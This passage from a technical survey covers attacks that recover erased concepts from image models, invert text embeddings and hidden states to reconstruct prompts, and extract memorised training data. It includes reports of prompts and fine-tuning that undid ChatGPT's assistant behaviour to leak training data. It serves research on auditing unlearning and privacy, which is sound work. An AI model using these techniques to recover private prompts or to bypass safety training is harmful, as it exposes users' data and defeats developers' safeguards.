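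Here $\tilde h$ is the rescaled activation, $b$ is a constant vector, and the $d_i$ are the dictionary's directions, usually called features. At most 32 of the coefficients $z_i$ can be nonzero for any one activation vector. This limit encourages features that represent something specific, such as fur or wheels, but does not guarantee it.

Shi and colleagues train the autoencoder only on activations of the original model, then use it to analyze activations from both the original and the erased model. They write prompts in pairs that differ only in the concept, such as the same street scene with a cat and with a dog, and measure how much each feature changes between the two. A feature scores highly if the change is large and consistent in the original model and mostly disappears in the erased one. Suppose a feature rises by 2.0 on average when the dog becomes a cat, with a standard deviation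 of 0.5. Its consistency is 2.0/0.5 = 4. If it rises by only 0.5 in the erased model, a quarter of the change has survived, and the score is 4 × (1 − 0.25) = 3.

The audit selects ten features at each of three places in the U-Net and adds them back while the erased model draws:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\sigma \odot \sum_{i \in S} \pi_i\, d_i$$

The set $S$ contains the ten features for that place, $\pi_i$ is the average change in feature $i$ in the original model, $\sigma$ undoes the rescaling, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. This addition is the same for every prompt, seed and position in the picture, which matters for the audit because it means the addition can't carry a particular image the way a seed can. Shi and colleagues also choose the features on some scenes, set the strength on another, and measure recovery on a scene used for neither. As a control, they assign the same values of $\pi_i$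 to other features chosen at random.

They tested six erasure methods on thirteen concepts. Of the 78 combinations, 67 had enough cases in which the original model drew the concept and the erased one didn't. They counted a concept as recovered if a detector found it at least 20 percentage points more often than with random features and a paired statistical test confirmed the difference. Concepts recovered in 26 of the 28 combinations with objects or nudity, 9 of the 20 with copyrighted characters or logos, and 5 of the 19 with artists' styles. After UCE, the detector found a cat in 76% of the pictures, against none with random features. For nudity, the rates ranged from 48% to 77% across five methods. The only style that recovered was Georges Seurat's, while Van Gogh's came back in at most 15% of pictures.

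These figures should be read with a good deal of caution, and Shi and colleagues give many of the reasons themselves. They ran every audit with two ways of choosing the places in the network and counted the better result for each combination. The two ways recovered 22 and 37 of the 67 separately, and 40 together. Earlier results on the test scenes had also influenced the design, so they call this part exploratory. When they fixed everything in advance and tried new scenes for the cat erased with UCE, the detector found a cat in 7 of 48 pictures (15%) and in none of the random controls. That rate is far below 76% and short of their own threshold. A small test on FLUX.1-schnell, a newer image model, gave 11 successes out of 48 for English springers and 8 for random features, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

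The detector can also make mistakes. Some pictures showed cat fur without a cat, and repeated bicycle frames sometimes displaced the requested person. Detections of Seurat depended partly on whether "pointillism" was available as another label, so the detector may have been responding to dots in general. However, three people judged a sample of the pictures of the erased cat and found a recognisable cat in the requested scene in 10 of 20, compared with 1 of 20 for the random control.

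Shi and colleagues take both the direction and the dictionary from the original model, so they interpret the audit as measuring how the erased model responds to information supplied from outside. If the concept returns, it may have survived in weakened form, the direction may have bypassed a blocked path, or the model may have built the concept from the supplied information. Their direction could produce the concept even when the prompt didn't mention it. They leave open how much information about the concept remains in the erased model, and they treat a failure to recover the concept as applying only to the directions, places and strengths they tried.

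Directions made for a different concept brought back the target in 4% of pictures on average, compared with 40% for the right ones, so a strong and meaningful direction is not enough if it is for the wrong concept. The later layers of the erased model evidently still react to the original model's signal for "cat" in roughly the same way as before. This is less surprising for five of the six methods, which changed only the cross-attention layers. ESD-u, which changes the other layers, was harder to reverse. Both failures among objects and nudity were with ESD-u, and one of the two ways of choosing places recovered nothing from it.

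The poor results for styles are probably due more to the test than to erasure. Shi and colleagues also tried adding the whole average difference between the original model's activations with and without the concept, instead of 30 selected features. This worked less well for objects (20% versus 68%) but better for styles (37% versus 24%), and it brought back the brushwork of Van Gogh, Monet and Ernst Ludwig Kirchner. A style may be spread across too many features for a small selection to capture.

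### A little more training

All the tests so far leave the model's weights unchanged. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, changed them slightly to see whether models would recover a concept that ESD or UCE had erased. Their first attack uses DreamBooth, another personalisation technique. It trains the model on a few pictures of the concept, paired with a rare word, and at the same time on ordinary pictures from the same general category, so that the model doesn't forget how to draw those.

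The second attack runs ESD backwards. To restore churches, it trains the model, when the prompt is "a photo of a church", to predict

$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c^*) + \gamma\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)\right]$$

where $c$ is the church prompt, $c^*$ is a related but more general one such as "a photo of a building", and $\gamma$ sets the strength. ESD had subtracted the term in brackets.

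Liu and Zhang report that erased concepts often returned with substantial visual fidelity after minimal training, and conclude that ESD and UCE suppress concepts without eliminating them. In the terms used earlier, the concepts are relearnable.

Recovering a concept with DreamBooth does not show that it had *remained* in the model, because DreamBooth is designed to teach models new things. Liu and Zhang note the paradox that any technique good enough to add a concept to a model can also undo its erasure. A successful attack therefore does not distinguish an erased model from one that never had the concept, and Ren and colleagues showed that a model trained without art can pick up a painter's style from a few dozen pictures. The reversed ESD attack uses no example pictures, but it may still supply the concept. Its formula takes the predictions from weights $\theta$, which Liu and Zhang distinguish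 from the erased model's weights $\theta'$. If $\theta$ is the original model, every training step gives the erased model information from the original about what a church looks like.

They also offer a formal criterion, under which a model has not genuinely lost a concept if a small change to the weights and the prompt gives that concept a probability above zero. Almost any image model would fail that test, including one that had never seen a church, because any probability above zero counts. It would be more informative to fine-tune the erased model and a retrained reference on the same pictures and count the steps until each draws the concept reliably. If the erased model takes 20 steps and the reference takes 500, only the erased model's weights can explain its head start.

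### Why the tests disagree

In *LURE* (2026), Sun, Yang and colleagues argue that a picture depends on the prompt, the weights and the latent, and that changing any of them can restore an erased concept. Erasure methods block some of these routes and leave others open, which explains much of the disagreement. UCE gives a concept's name new keys and values, but a learned word can restore the concept without using that name. STEREO trains against attacks through the text, so a learned word fails and starting from a half-finished picture works better.

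The tests also differ in how much they give away:

| Test | What it hands to the erased model |
|---|---|
| Prompt search | A string of tokens |
| Added noise | The concept's name, and a choice of the best of 24 pictures |
| Textual inversion | 768 numbers fitted to a set of examples |
| SAE-Audit | One fixed direction at each of three places, taken from the original model |
| Finishing a picture | A latent after 5 or 10 of the original model's 50 steps |
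| Classifier guidance | A correction at every step from a network that recognises the concept |
| Inpainting | About 81% of a picture of the concept |
| Diffusion inversion | 16,384 numbers fitted to one picture |
| DreamBooth | Example pictures, and permission to change the weights |

For STEREO, the recovery rate rises with the amount of visual information supplied. It was 3.2% with five steps of help and 21.2% with ten, and TINA+ reached 66% to 80% on objects with a complete seed. This pattern might come from a model whose visual knowledge is intact behind a blocked text path, or from one that has lost the concept and relies more and more on its input. Running the same series on a model trained without the concept would distinguish between these explanations, which more tests of this kind on the same model can't do.

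Some of the disagreement comes from how well the search worked. After UCE erased Van Gogh's style, the prompt search of Zhang and colleagues recovered it 96% of the time, and SAE-Audit 15% of the time. Since a short prompt could recover the style, the low figure is almost certainly a failure of the audit's 30 features. Results can also differ when two groups use the same test. Pham and colleagues and Lu and colleagues both used textual inversion on objects erased with UCE and ESD-u, and nine of their ten objects were the same. Pham and colleagues recovered about 60% after either method. Lu and colleagues, who trained their own erased models and used more examples and a slower search, recovered 71% after UCE and 32% after ESD-u. Pham and colleagues' results suggest that the two methods are equally weak, while Lu and colleagues' suggest that erased objects can be recovered more than twice as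 often after UCE.

Agreement between tests is stronger evidence than any single result, provided the tests don't share a flaw. Suppose a model that retains the concept is three times as likely to pass each of two tests as a model that lacks it. If the tests' errors are unrelated, passing both multiplies the odds by nine, and an auditor who started at 50% should end at 90%. If a model that lacks the concept passes both for the same reason, the second test adds nothing and the auditor should stay at 75%. Textual inversion and DreamBooth could share a flaw because both learn from example pictures, as could SAE-Audit and the finishing test because both rely on the original model. A short prompt and a learned direction have little in common, so their agreement would count for more.

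By this standard, the evidence against UCE is strong. Short prompts, learned word embeddings and partly generated images all bring back the concepts it erased, because it edits only the matrices that process the text.

By contrast, none of the tests in Lu and colleagues' table recovered more than 6.5% after gradient ascent, even though the tests used quite different inputs. But all of them left the model's weights unchanged. Lu and colleagues ran gradient ascent for no more than 60 training steps, because longer runs damage the rest of the model, and a change made that quickly might be reversed just as quickly. The obvious next experiment is to retrain the model briefly on part of the concept, such as church fronts, and then test it on church interiors. The model trained without churches would serve as the comparison.

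## Recovering text from embeddings and hidden states

All the tests of erased image models so far required the model to generate an image. An auditor can also examine a model before it produces any output, by taking one of its internal vectors and reconstructing the text that led to it. This method, called embedding inversion, inverts an encoder rather than a generator. It often recovers the text word for word, but some versions would work just as well on a model that had never been trained.

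### Guessing a text and correcting it

Many search systems store documents as embeddings in a vector database. A company may send only the embeddings to the database's operator and keep the documents to itself, in the belief that nobody can read the vectors. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, tested this belief with a method called vec2text. They assumed an attacker who has a vector $e$ and can run the embedding model $\phi$ on other texts. The attacker looks for

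$$\hat{x} = \arg\max_x\; \cos(\phi(x), e)$$

where the cosine is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction. Nobody can try every possible text, so vec2text trains two language models to guide the search. The first has learnt from millions of passages and their vectors to guess a text from a vector. The attacker embeds this guess and gives the second model the target vector, the guess's vector, the difference between them and the words of the guess. The second model writes a corrected text, the attacker embeds that, and the cycle repeats. In the best version, called beam search, the attacker keeps several corrections at each round and continues with those whose vectors lie closest to the target.

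The repeated correction greatly improves recovery. On 32-token passages embedded with GTR-base, an openly released model, the first guess's embedding had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 with the target embedding, but the guess never matched the passage exactly. Fifty rounds of correction recovered 40.6% of the passages exactly, and adding beam search raised this to 92.0%. For an OpenAI embedding model of the time, the best setting recovered 60.9% of passages of about 32 tokens but only 8.0% of passages averaging 81 tokens.

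A vector has plenty of room for a short text, and the difficulty lies in reading the text back out. A 32-token passage carries at most 479 bits, or 60 bytes, with a vocabulary of 32,000, while GTR-base's 768 numbers take up 1,536 bytes at 16 bits each.

Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, repeated the GTR experiment and recovered 94% of the passages. They used the inverter that Morris and colleagues had released, so they confirmed the measurement without repeating the training. They also found that an inverter's performance depends heavily on text length. An inverter trained on passages of up to 128 tokens recovered only 4.8% of 32-token passages from the OpenAI model's embeddings. Morris and colleagues had used a separate, unreleased inverter for those passages.

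A low recovery rate can therefore reflect a poor match between inverter and text. Small disturbances to the vector can also lower it. When Seputis and colleagues rounded each number in the vector to 8 bits, the BLEU score, which measures overlapping word sequences on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 59.1 to 19.0 on one collection, while search quality stayed the same. The rounded vectors could still hold far more information than the texts contained. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) shows that an inverter designed for noisy vectors can recover considerable text from embeddings that noise was supposed to protect.

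In November 2026, Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, tested vec2text on two commercial embedding models, using 800 texts of 60 to 80 characters in each category:

| Texts recovered exactly (%) | GTR-base | Mistral's mistral-embed | OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 14.8 | 31.6 | 47.4 |
| General instructions | 11.1 | 18.5 | 24.5 |
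| General instructions, paraphrased | 8.1 | 12.6 | 19.8 |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0 | 9.9 | 14.4 |
| Code snippets | 6.0 | 7.0 | 9.8 |

These experiments used five rounds of correction and no beam search, so the GTR column does not contradict the earlier 92%. The differences between the rows are more interesting, because the texts in every row are about the same length.

### Words that the inverter supplies

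An inverter draws on two sources of information, which Bayes' rule separates:

$$p(x \mid e) \propto p(e \mid x)\,p(x)$$

The factor $p(e\mid x)$ measures how well the text $x$ fits the vector, and $p(x)$ is how likely the text is before we know the vector. If every text had its own vector and the search were perfect, only one text would fit and $p(x)$ would not matter. With a noisy vector or an imperfect search, several texts seem to fit about equally well, and the inverter returns the one most like ordinary writing.

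This may explain part of the table. Many health questions begin with a phrase like "What are the symptoms of", so the inverter might only need to recover the name of the disease from the vector. Elaasar and Lopes consider this possible but did not test it. For example, they did not run a control with shuffled vectors, which would show how often the inverter is right when the vector belongs to a different text.

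Other results suggest that both sources contribute. On clinical notes with invented names inserted, vec2text was most accurate on generic words such as "arrived" and least accurate on specialised terms. It turned the name "Rhona Arntson" into "Rhona Arpson", which looks like a plausible guess from partial information about the name. But Seputis and colleagues recovered 36% of easy passwords, 22% of medium ones and 4% of hard ones from the OpenAI model's vectors. Knowledge of English is little help with a password like "jdysfguda18", so the vector must have provided much of that information.

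The two sources are easier to tell apart in ZSinvert, the method Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2025) present in *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion*. It is "zero-shot" because it needs no inverter trained for the particular embedding model. An ordinary language model proposes likely next words, and the search keeps the partial texts whose embeddings come closest to the target. The search first prompts the model with "tell me a story", then repeatedly prompts it for sentences similar to the best result so far. Finally, a correction model, trained once on a different encoder, rewrites the candidates without seeing the target vector.

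For GTR-base, this last step raised the word overlap with the original text from 32 to 54 on a 100-point scale, even though the text's cosine similarity to the target vector fell from 0.94 to 0.87. The correction model could not have got any more information from the vector, so the improvement came from what it had learnt about typical errors and passages. Conversely, *Denoising-Aware Inversion* reports that in tests on noisy vectors, ZSinvert's output reached cosine similarities of 0.85 to 0.96 but had almost no text in common with the original.

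Newer methods need less preparation. According to the overview in *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026), ALGEN uses a few leaked vectors to learn a linear map from the target model's vectors to those of the attacker's model, and Zero2Text updates such a map during the search. Both still rely on a language model to write the text, so it is again unclear how much of the wording comes from the vectors and how much from the language model.

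### Why two prompts almost never share a hidden state

A language model's hidden states are even more revealing than the embeddings in a search system. In October 2025, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that different prompts almost always lead to different hidden states. Their theorem covers decoder-only transformers, the usual design for chatbots, with a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length. Suppose one draws the starting weights at random from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian, and trains the model for $T$ steps of gradient descent with step sizes between 0 and 1. If $r(s;\theta_T)$ is the final hidden state at the last token of prompt $s$, then with probability 1

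$$s \neq s' \;\Rightarrow\; r(s;\theta_T) \neq r(s';\theta_T)$$

for all prompts $s$ and $s'$ up to the maximum length. A function with this property is called injective.

The proof begins with two fixed prompts and treats the distance between their hidden states as a function of the weights:

$$h(\theta) = \|r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta)\|_2^2$$

The prompts collide, or share a hidden state, exactly where $h(\theta)=0$. Every part of the network is a real-analytic function, meaning that near any point it equals a convergent power series. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, much as a polynomial in one variable is either zero everywhere or has finitely many roots.

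One setting of the weights that gives the two prompts different hidden states is enough to rule out the first case. If the prompts' last tokens differ, switching off the rest of the network leaves a hidden state that depends only on the last token's embedding and position. If the prompts first differ earlier, an attention head can copy information from that position to the end. Random starting weights therefore avoid a collision between these two prompts with probability 1. Because there are only finitely many pairs of prompts, and a finite union of sets of measure zero has measure zero, the weights also avoid all collisions with probability 1.

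The proof must also show that training cannot create a collision. One training step changes the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta - \eta\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta)$. This map is also analytic, and outside a set of measure zero it cannot flatten a small region of weights to zero volume. Randomly chosen starting weights therefore have zero probability of ending up in the collision set. Safety fine-tuning by gradient descent adds more steps of this kind, so the result should hold for the fine-tuned model too.

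The theorem complements Jiang and Haghtalab's, which showed that every output has at least one corresponding input if inputs can be arbitrary vectors. Here the inputs are ordinary token sequences, and no two lead to the same hidden state.

The theorem doesn't account for the limited precision with which real computers store numbers. GPT-2 small accepts 1,024 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, so a full prompt can carry about 16,000 bits. Its last hidden state has 768 numbers, or 12,288 bits at 16-bit precision. Since there are more possible prompts than hidden states, some prompts must produce the same hidden state. Such collisions are hard to find in practice. Nikolaou and colleagues made about five billion comparisons between 100,000 prompts and found none. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, found none in Llama and Qwen models at full precision or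 with hidden states rounded to 8 bits, but found a small number at 4 bits.

### Reading a prompt back token by token

Nikolaou and colleagues also give an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers the prompt. It exploits the fact that the hidden state at each position depends only on the tokens up to that position. Suppose the vocabulary consists of a, b and c, and somebody has obtained the two hidden states of the prompt "a b". For simplicity, let each state have two numbers, and let the first observed state be (0.2, 0.9). One runs the model on each possible first token:

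- a gives (0.2, 0.9)
- b gives (0.7, 0.1)
- c gives (0.5, 0.5)

Only "a" matches, so the first token is "a". One then runs the model on "a a", "a b" and "a c" and compares the results with the second observed state. Only "a b" matches, so the second token is "b".

This takes at most three trials per position, so a ten-token prompt needs no more than 30. With only the last hidden state, one might have to try all $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ prompts of that length, because one could not confirm the first token before guessing the others. SIPIT therefore needs the hidden states at every position. The theorem implies that the last state alone determines the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for recovering the prompt from that state to future work.

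For GPT-2 small, trying tokens in random order took over an hour per prompt. SIPIT uses gradients to try the more likely tokens first, which reduced the average to 28 seconds. It recovered all 100 of the 20-token test prompts exactly. Ten of them were random strings of tokens, so the method evidently does not depend on the text making sense.

*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, July 2026) studied a slower variant on the same model. At each position, the method adjusts a continuous vector until the model's hidden state matches the observed one, then finds the nearest real tokens and checks which of them reproduces the state. With up to 1,000 adjustments and 2,000 candidate tokens, it recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly. Doubling the adjustment limit and allowing 10,000 candidates, about a fifth of the vocabulary, raised this to 97.5%. In a direct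 comparison, SIPIT recovered every prompt and was at least 27 times faster.

Their variant failed most often on "the", the comma, "and" and "of", but recovered names and technical terms almost perfectly. Common words have embeddings that lie close together, so a tiny error can produce the wrong word. In vec2text, by contrast, generic words were the easiest to recover, as expected, because its inverter relies partly on learned language patterns.

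An auditor could also recognise when the variant has failed to recover a prompt, without knowing the original text. After each token is chosen, the auditor can run it through the model and measure how far the resulting state is from the observed one. By the end of a prompt, the accumulated error was about ten orders of magnitude larger for failed recoveries than for exact ones.

### Recovering a prompt from next-token probabilities

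Outsiders rarely see hidden states, but some providers reveal the probabilities of possible next tokens, and these contain nearly the same information. By the softmax formula, the difference between two log probabilities is

$$\log p_i - \log p_j = (u_i - u_j)\cdot h$$

where $h$ is the final hidden state and $u_i$ is the row of the output matrix for token $i$. Each such difference is a linear equation in $h$. If the hidden state has 4,096 numbers, then 4,096 suitable differences determine it, and someone who does not know the output matrix still obtains it up to a fixed linear transformation.

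In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) used this fact to compress the probabilities from many steps of an answer. They then trained an inverter to reconstruct the hidden prompt from the compressed probabilities. On Llama 2 Chat, they recovered 51% of instructions exactly, compared with 23% for the best earlier method. On requests for code, they recovered 60%.

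They also compared Llama 2 before and after the training that turned it into a chatbot, which included safety fine-tuning. On a set of conversations that includes harmful requests, one version of their inverter recovered 35.4% of prompts from the base model and 9.9% from the chat model. A likely reason for the drop is that refusals to very different requests begin similarly, so the first few steps of the output carry less information about the request. On requests for code, prompts were slightly easier to recover from the chat model than from the base model (56.7% versus 48.1%). An auditor who treated the recovery rate as a measure of stored knowledge would wrongly conclude that the chat model had forgotten most of what it knew about harmful subjects.

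### What the prompt contained and what the model learned

All these methods recover text that somebody gave the model. This matters for privacy, and Nikolaou and colleagues argue that companies should protect stored hidden states as carefully as prompts. But an auditor who runs a fine-tuned model has usually typed the prompt, so they gain nothing by recovering it.

The theorem holds for random weights before the first training step, so SIPIT should recover the sentence "Paris is the capital of France" even from a network that has never seen any text. It should do the same for a model that has learned the fact, one that refuses to state it, and a reference model retrained without it. The likelihood ratio used earlier for TINA+ is therefore 1 here, and a successful recovery should not change an auditor's opinion. Von Strauss found that in a small GPT-2 trained from scratch, the separation between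 prompts, adjusted for the overall size of the hidden states, showed no systematic change during training, so learning about the world apparently did little to make prompts easier or harder to tell apart.

An auditor might try to get around this by asking about something the prompt does not state. In a method called verbalisation, the auditor feeds a model's hidden states to a second language model, the reader, and asks it questions about them. Suppose a developer has made a model forget France's capital. The auditor gives that model the words "the capital of France", passes its hidden states to the reader, and asks which city the words refer to. If the reader answers "Paris", it may seem to have found the forgotten fact.

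*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model trained to read hidden states can do well on factual questions by working out the question from those states and answering it from its own knowledge. On questions such as which currency a country uses, a trained reader of Llama 3's hidden states averaged 64% correct, as did the same kind of model given only the original text. The researchers then trained an inverter to reconstruct the text from the hidden states and had an ordinary model answer from the reconstruction. On currencies, that model was right 82% of the time, compared with 79% for the reader.

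In another experiment, Li and colleagues gave the reader knowledge that the examined model lacked, and the reader often answered from its own knowledge. The same problem would arise in an audit of an unlearned model if the reader still had knowledge of the forgotten fact. The auditor could use a reader without that knowledge, or show the same reader hidden states from a retrained reference model. If the reader outputs "Paris" just as often for the reference model, its answers are no evidence that the unlearned model has retained the fact.

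### When inversion does show what a model learned

Inverting CLIP can reveal something that nobody put in. CLIP consists of an image encoder $V$ and a text encoder $T$, which learn from captioned pictures to give matching images and captions similar vectors. It doesn't generate pictures. However, Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues (2024), in *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?*, started from random noise and gradually changed the pixels of an image $x$ to match a prompt $p$:

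$$\max_x\; \cos\big(V(A(x)),\, T(p)\big) - R(x)$$

The function $A$ randomly changes colour and position at each step, so that the image has to match in many variations, and $R$ penalises rough or extreme pixel values.

Some innocuously worded prompts led to sexual images. Stable Diffusion's safety filter flagged the results for "A beautiful landscape" in three separate attempts, and it flagged 94 of 100 images for the name of one film actor. In CLIP's vector space, the words closest to the landscape prompt were harmless, like "scenic" and "mountains", but those closest to the finished image included many obscenities. For the prompt "A successful student in university", another CLIP model classified 98% of the images as showing a man.

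Vec2text starts with a vector that the encoder computed from a particular text, and it succeeds if it returns that text. Kazemi and colleagues started with the vector of a text prompt, so there was no original picture to recover, and the prompt mentioned nothing sexual. Since the nudity was in neither the prompt nor the noise, it must have come from the associations in CLIP's weights, unless the search procedure itself favoured it. Polowczyk and colleagues' test with male and female anatomy was persuasive for the same reason.

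A comparison between training sets supports this interpretation. OpenAI has not published the original CLIP's training data. When Kazemi and colleagues repeated the experiment with celebrity names on a model of the same design trained on LAION-2B, a public collection of web images, the filter flagged notably fewer images. The number rose again with LAION-400M, an earlier collection known to contain explicit material. Because the search procedure was the same, the differences probably come from what each model had learned. The exact rates are less reliable, because the filter also uses a CLIP model and may flag patterns that would not look sexual to a person.

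Inverting CLIP can also produce meaningless matches. *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (2025) points out that natural images and noise-like patterns can have the same CLIP embedding, so a high cosine similarity does not mean that the search has found what the model associates with a prompt. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025), the same kind of search produced mainly noise with ordinary CLIP models, but recognisable paintings and public figures with models trained to resist small, deliberate changes to an image. A noisy result from an ordinary model is therefore poor evidence that the model has not learned a face.

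### Testing an edited text encoder

Embedding inversion could still help audit concept erasure methods that edit the text encoder of an image model. *TEA* trains the encoder to represent prompts that contain the concept like prompts that don't. It derives an upper limit on the risk that the concept appears, and this limit depends partly on how much the two sets of representations still differ. *Erasing Concepts from Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Few-shot Unlearning* (2024) slightly changes CLIP's text encoder to move a concept towards its neighbours. *CLIPErase* (2024) edits CLIP itself and reports that, with the edited text encoder in Stable Diffusion, a detector found apples in 2% of pictures that should have contained them, down from 100%. It also plots the embeddings in two dimensions before and after the edit.

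An inverter could examine more of the representation than such a plot shows. But simply recovering the words "Van Gogh" from the edited encoder's vectors would prove little. CLIP's text encoder also processes its input from left to right, so the argument behind the injectivity theorem should apply to it. It would distinguish "Van Gogh" from "Monet" even with random weights, just as it would distinguish two invented names. The useful quantity is how much of the original difference remains:

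$$\rho = \frac{\|\tau_\theta(p_c) - \tau_\theta(p_0)\|}{\|\tau(p_c) - \tau(p_0)\|}$$

Here $\tau$ is the original text encoder, $\tau_\theta$ the edited one, $p_c$ a prompt that names the concept, and $p_0$ the same prompt without that name. If $\rho$ were 0.05 for Van Gogh and 0.95 for Monet, the edit would have selectively merged Van Gogh's name with a neutral prompt. If both were close to 1, the edit might have moved Van Gogh's name elsewhere in embedding space without merging it with anything.

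Two inverters could distinguish these cases better than one. The auditor would train the first on vectors from the original encoder and the second on vectors from the edited one, then run both on the edited encoder's vectors for "a wheat field in the style of Van Gogh". The first would roughly stand in for the U-Net, which was also trained on the original encoder's vectors. If the first output "Monet" or no painter at all while the second still output "Van Gogh", the edited vectors would still encode the name, but in a form that the U-Net probably misinterprets. A small adapter might then translate it back, although anyone with the weights could more easily reinstall the original encoder. To keep the inverters from guessing a famous painter, the auditor should use random combinations of scenes and artists and include shuffled vectors as a control.

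Nobody appears to have published such a test. Shi and colleagues come closest. They compare how an erased model and the original respond to matched prompts, but they do so inside the image-making network, and most of the methods they audit don't change the text encoder.

Even if such a test succeeded, it would be evidence about the name, not the style. To test what the edited encoder still associates with the name, one could use Kazemi and colleagues' method to optimise an image to match the edited vector for "Van Gogh", measuring the match with CLIP's original image encoder. If swirling strokes appeared in that image but not in one made the same way for an invented painter's name, that would be evidence that the text encoder had kept the association.

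## Extracting memorised training data after fine-tuning

Unlike recovering a prompt from hidden states, training-data extraction looks for text that no user supplied. If a language model writes out a page of a novel after seeing only the sentence before it, the page almost certainly comes from the weights. An auditor can run the same test before and after safety fine-tuning to see whether fine-tuning removed the page from the weights or only stopped the model from producing it.

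### Three definitions of memorisation

Under the most common definition, *discoverable memorisation*, a tester who already has the training text gives the model the first part of a passage and checks whether it produces the rest. For example, if a training document contains "The caretaker locked the east gate at nine and fed the two grey cats" and the model completes the sentence exactly from its first six words, the sentence counts as memorised. The opening supplies part of the answer, which weakens the test. A model can finish a list of the months without having memorised any particular document, and it may complete a passage from a long opening but not from a short one.

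A passage is *extractably memorised* if someone who doesn't have it can find a prompt that makes the model produce it. For example, a user might ask for something unrelated and receive a stranger's email signature that also appears in the training data. This definition is closer to the risk people worry about, but the result depends on how skilfully the researcher searches. The researcher also needs the training data, or something like it, to recognise a success.

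*Counterfactual memorisation*, which Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues proposed in 2021, compares models trained with and without a document $x$:

$$\text{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}\left[M(\theta_S, x)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{S' \not\ni x}\left[M(\theta_{S'}, x)\right]$$

Here $\theta_S$ is a model trained on the data set $S$, and $M$ measures how well it predicts the document. If models trained on a local news report predict 90% of its words correctly and models trained without it predict 40%, the score is 0.5. A multiplication table scores close to zero because every model can predict it. This is the only one of the three definitions that includes a comparison with models retrained without the document, but it requires training many models, which is hardly feasible for a commercial-scale system. It also gives a low score to a famous speech that appears on thousands of websites, even though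 every model can recite it, because removing one copy changes nothing.

(A fourth approach counts a passage as memorised if a prompt shorter than the passage can produce it.)

### Why a long match is hard to explain by chance

A model produces a passage $z$ after a given opening with a probability that is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$p_z = \prod_t p(z_t \mid z_{<t})$$

The probability of generating a passage is the product of its token probabilities, so it falls quickly with length. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 90% would produce a particular 50-token passage only $0.9^{50} \approx 0.5\%$ of the time, and ordinary prose is much less predictable than that. Researchers therefore usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words.

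Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, calculated this probability directly instead of sampling. They gave the model 50 tokens from a book and counted the next 50 as extracted if $p_z$ was at least 0.1%, which requires an average probability of about 87% per token. They then checked the threshold on books published in 2025, after the Llama 3.1 models were trained. Apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, none of the approximately 62,000 overlapping passages from one of these novels had a probability above $10^{-13}$%, a trillion times below the threshold.

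This negative control is much better than the untrained network used to check TINA+, because Llama 3.1 writes fluent English and lacks only the novel. Its failure to continue the novel shows that fluency alone doesn't produce long matches.

A second control used Phi 4, a model that Microsoft did not train on whole copyrighted books. Cooper and colleagues could extract only four short stretches of one such book from it, all famous quotations, including passages from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama. A long match is thus strong evidence that the model has stored the passage, but it does not show which copy the model learned it from.

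None of this reasoning applies if the target is in the prompt, because the model can simply copy it.

### The first large extractions

Carlini, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, applied the same idea to pictures. They took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated images in Stable Diffusion's training set and generated 500 pictures from each caption, 175 million in all. When many random seeds produced nearly the same picture, they compared it with the training image. They found that 94 images were copies by their strict measure of pixel distance.

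That number is tiny, and the researchers had chosen the images most likely to be memorised. But each of these copies is stronger evidence about the weights than a picture regenerated by diffusion inversion, because neither a caption nor a random seed could have supplied the details.

Researchers soon asked whether the training that turns language models into chatbots prevents extraction. A chatbot tends to answer a passage instead of continuing it, so the standard test finds very little. Nasr, Rando and colleagues (ICLR 2025) undid this behaviour with an unusual prompt that made the model stop acting as an assistant and, separately, by using the provider's public fine-tuning service. They recovered thousands of training examples from OpenAI's ChatGPT. A 2023 version of the work had already reported more than 10,000 examples for about $200 worth of queries.

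The fine-tuning attack bears most directly on residual knowledge. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, explains that the aim was to recover text from the model's earlier training, not from the fine-tuning data. The results included pieces of *New York Times* articles. The deployed chatbot would not normally produce this text, but further training brought it back, so the model must have retained it.

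### Whole books

Later work moved from scattered snippets to complete books. Cooper and colleagues tested 14 models with downloadable weights on 200 books, trying to extract a passage starting every ten characters. They then calculated the share of each book covered by at least one extracted passage.

For Llama 3.1 70B, the share was about 96% for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and below 0.4% for *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the writers suing Meta, the model's developer. Most of the 200 books were closer to *Sandman Slim*. When the researchers drew random passages from Books3, the collection of pirated books that contained both novels, this model had memorised only about 0.6% of them. That average alone would not show an auditor that the model could reproduce a few books almost entirely, so a claim that a model has forgotten a particular work needs a test on that work.

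They also tried to recover all of *Harry Potter* in a single run. They gave Llama 3.1 70B the first six tokens of the book and let it continue, always choosing high-probability text. Whenever the model stopped at the end of a chapter, they inserted the next chapter heading. The model's own output soon replaced the opening in its context, but the model still produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1.

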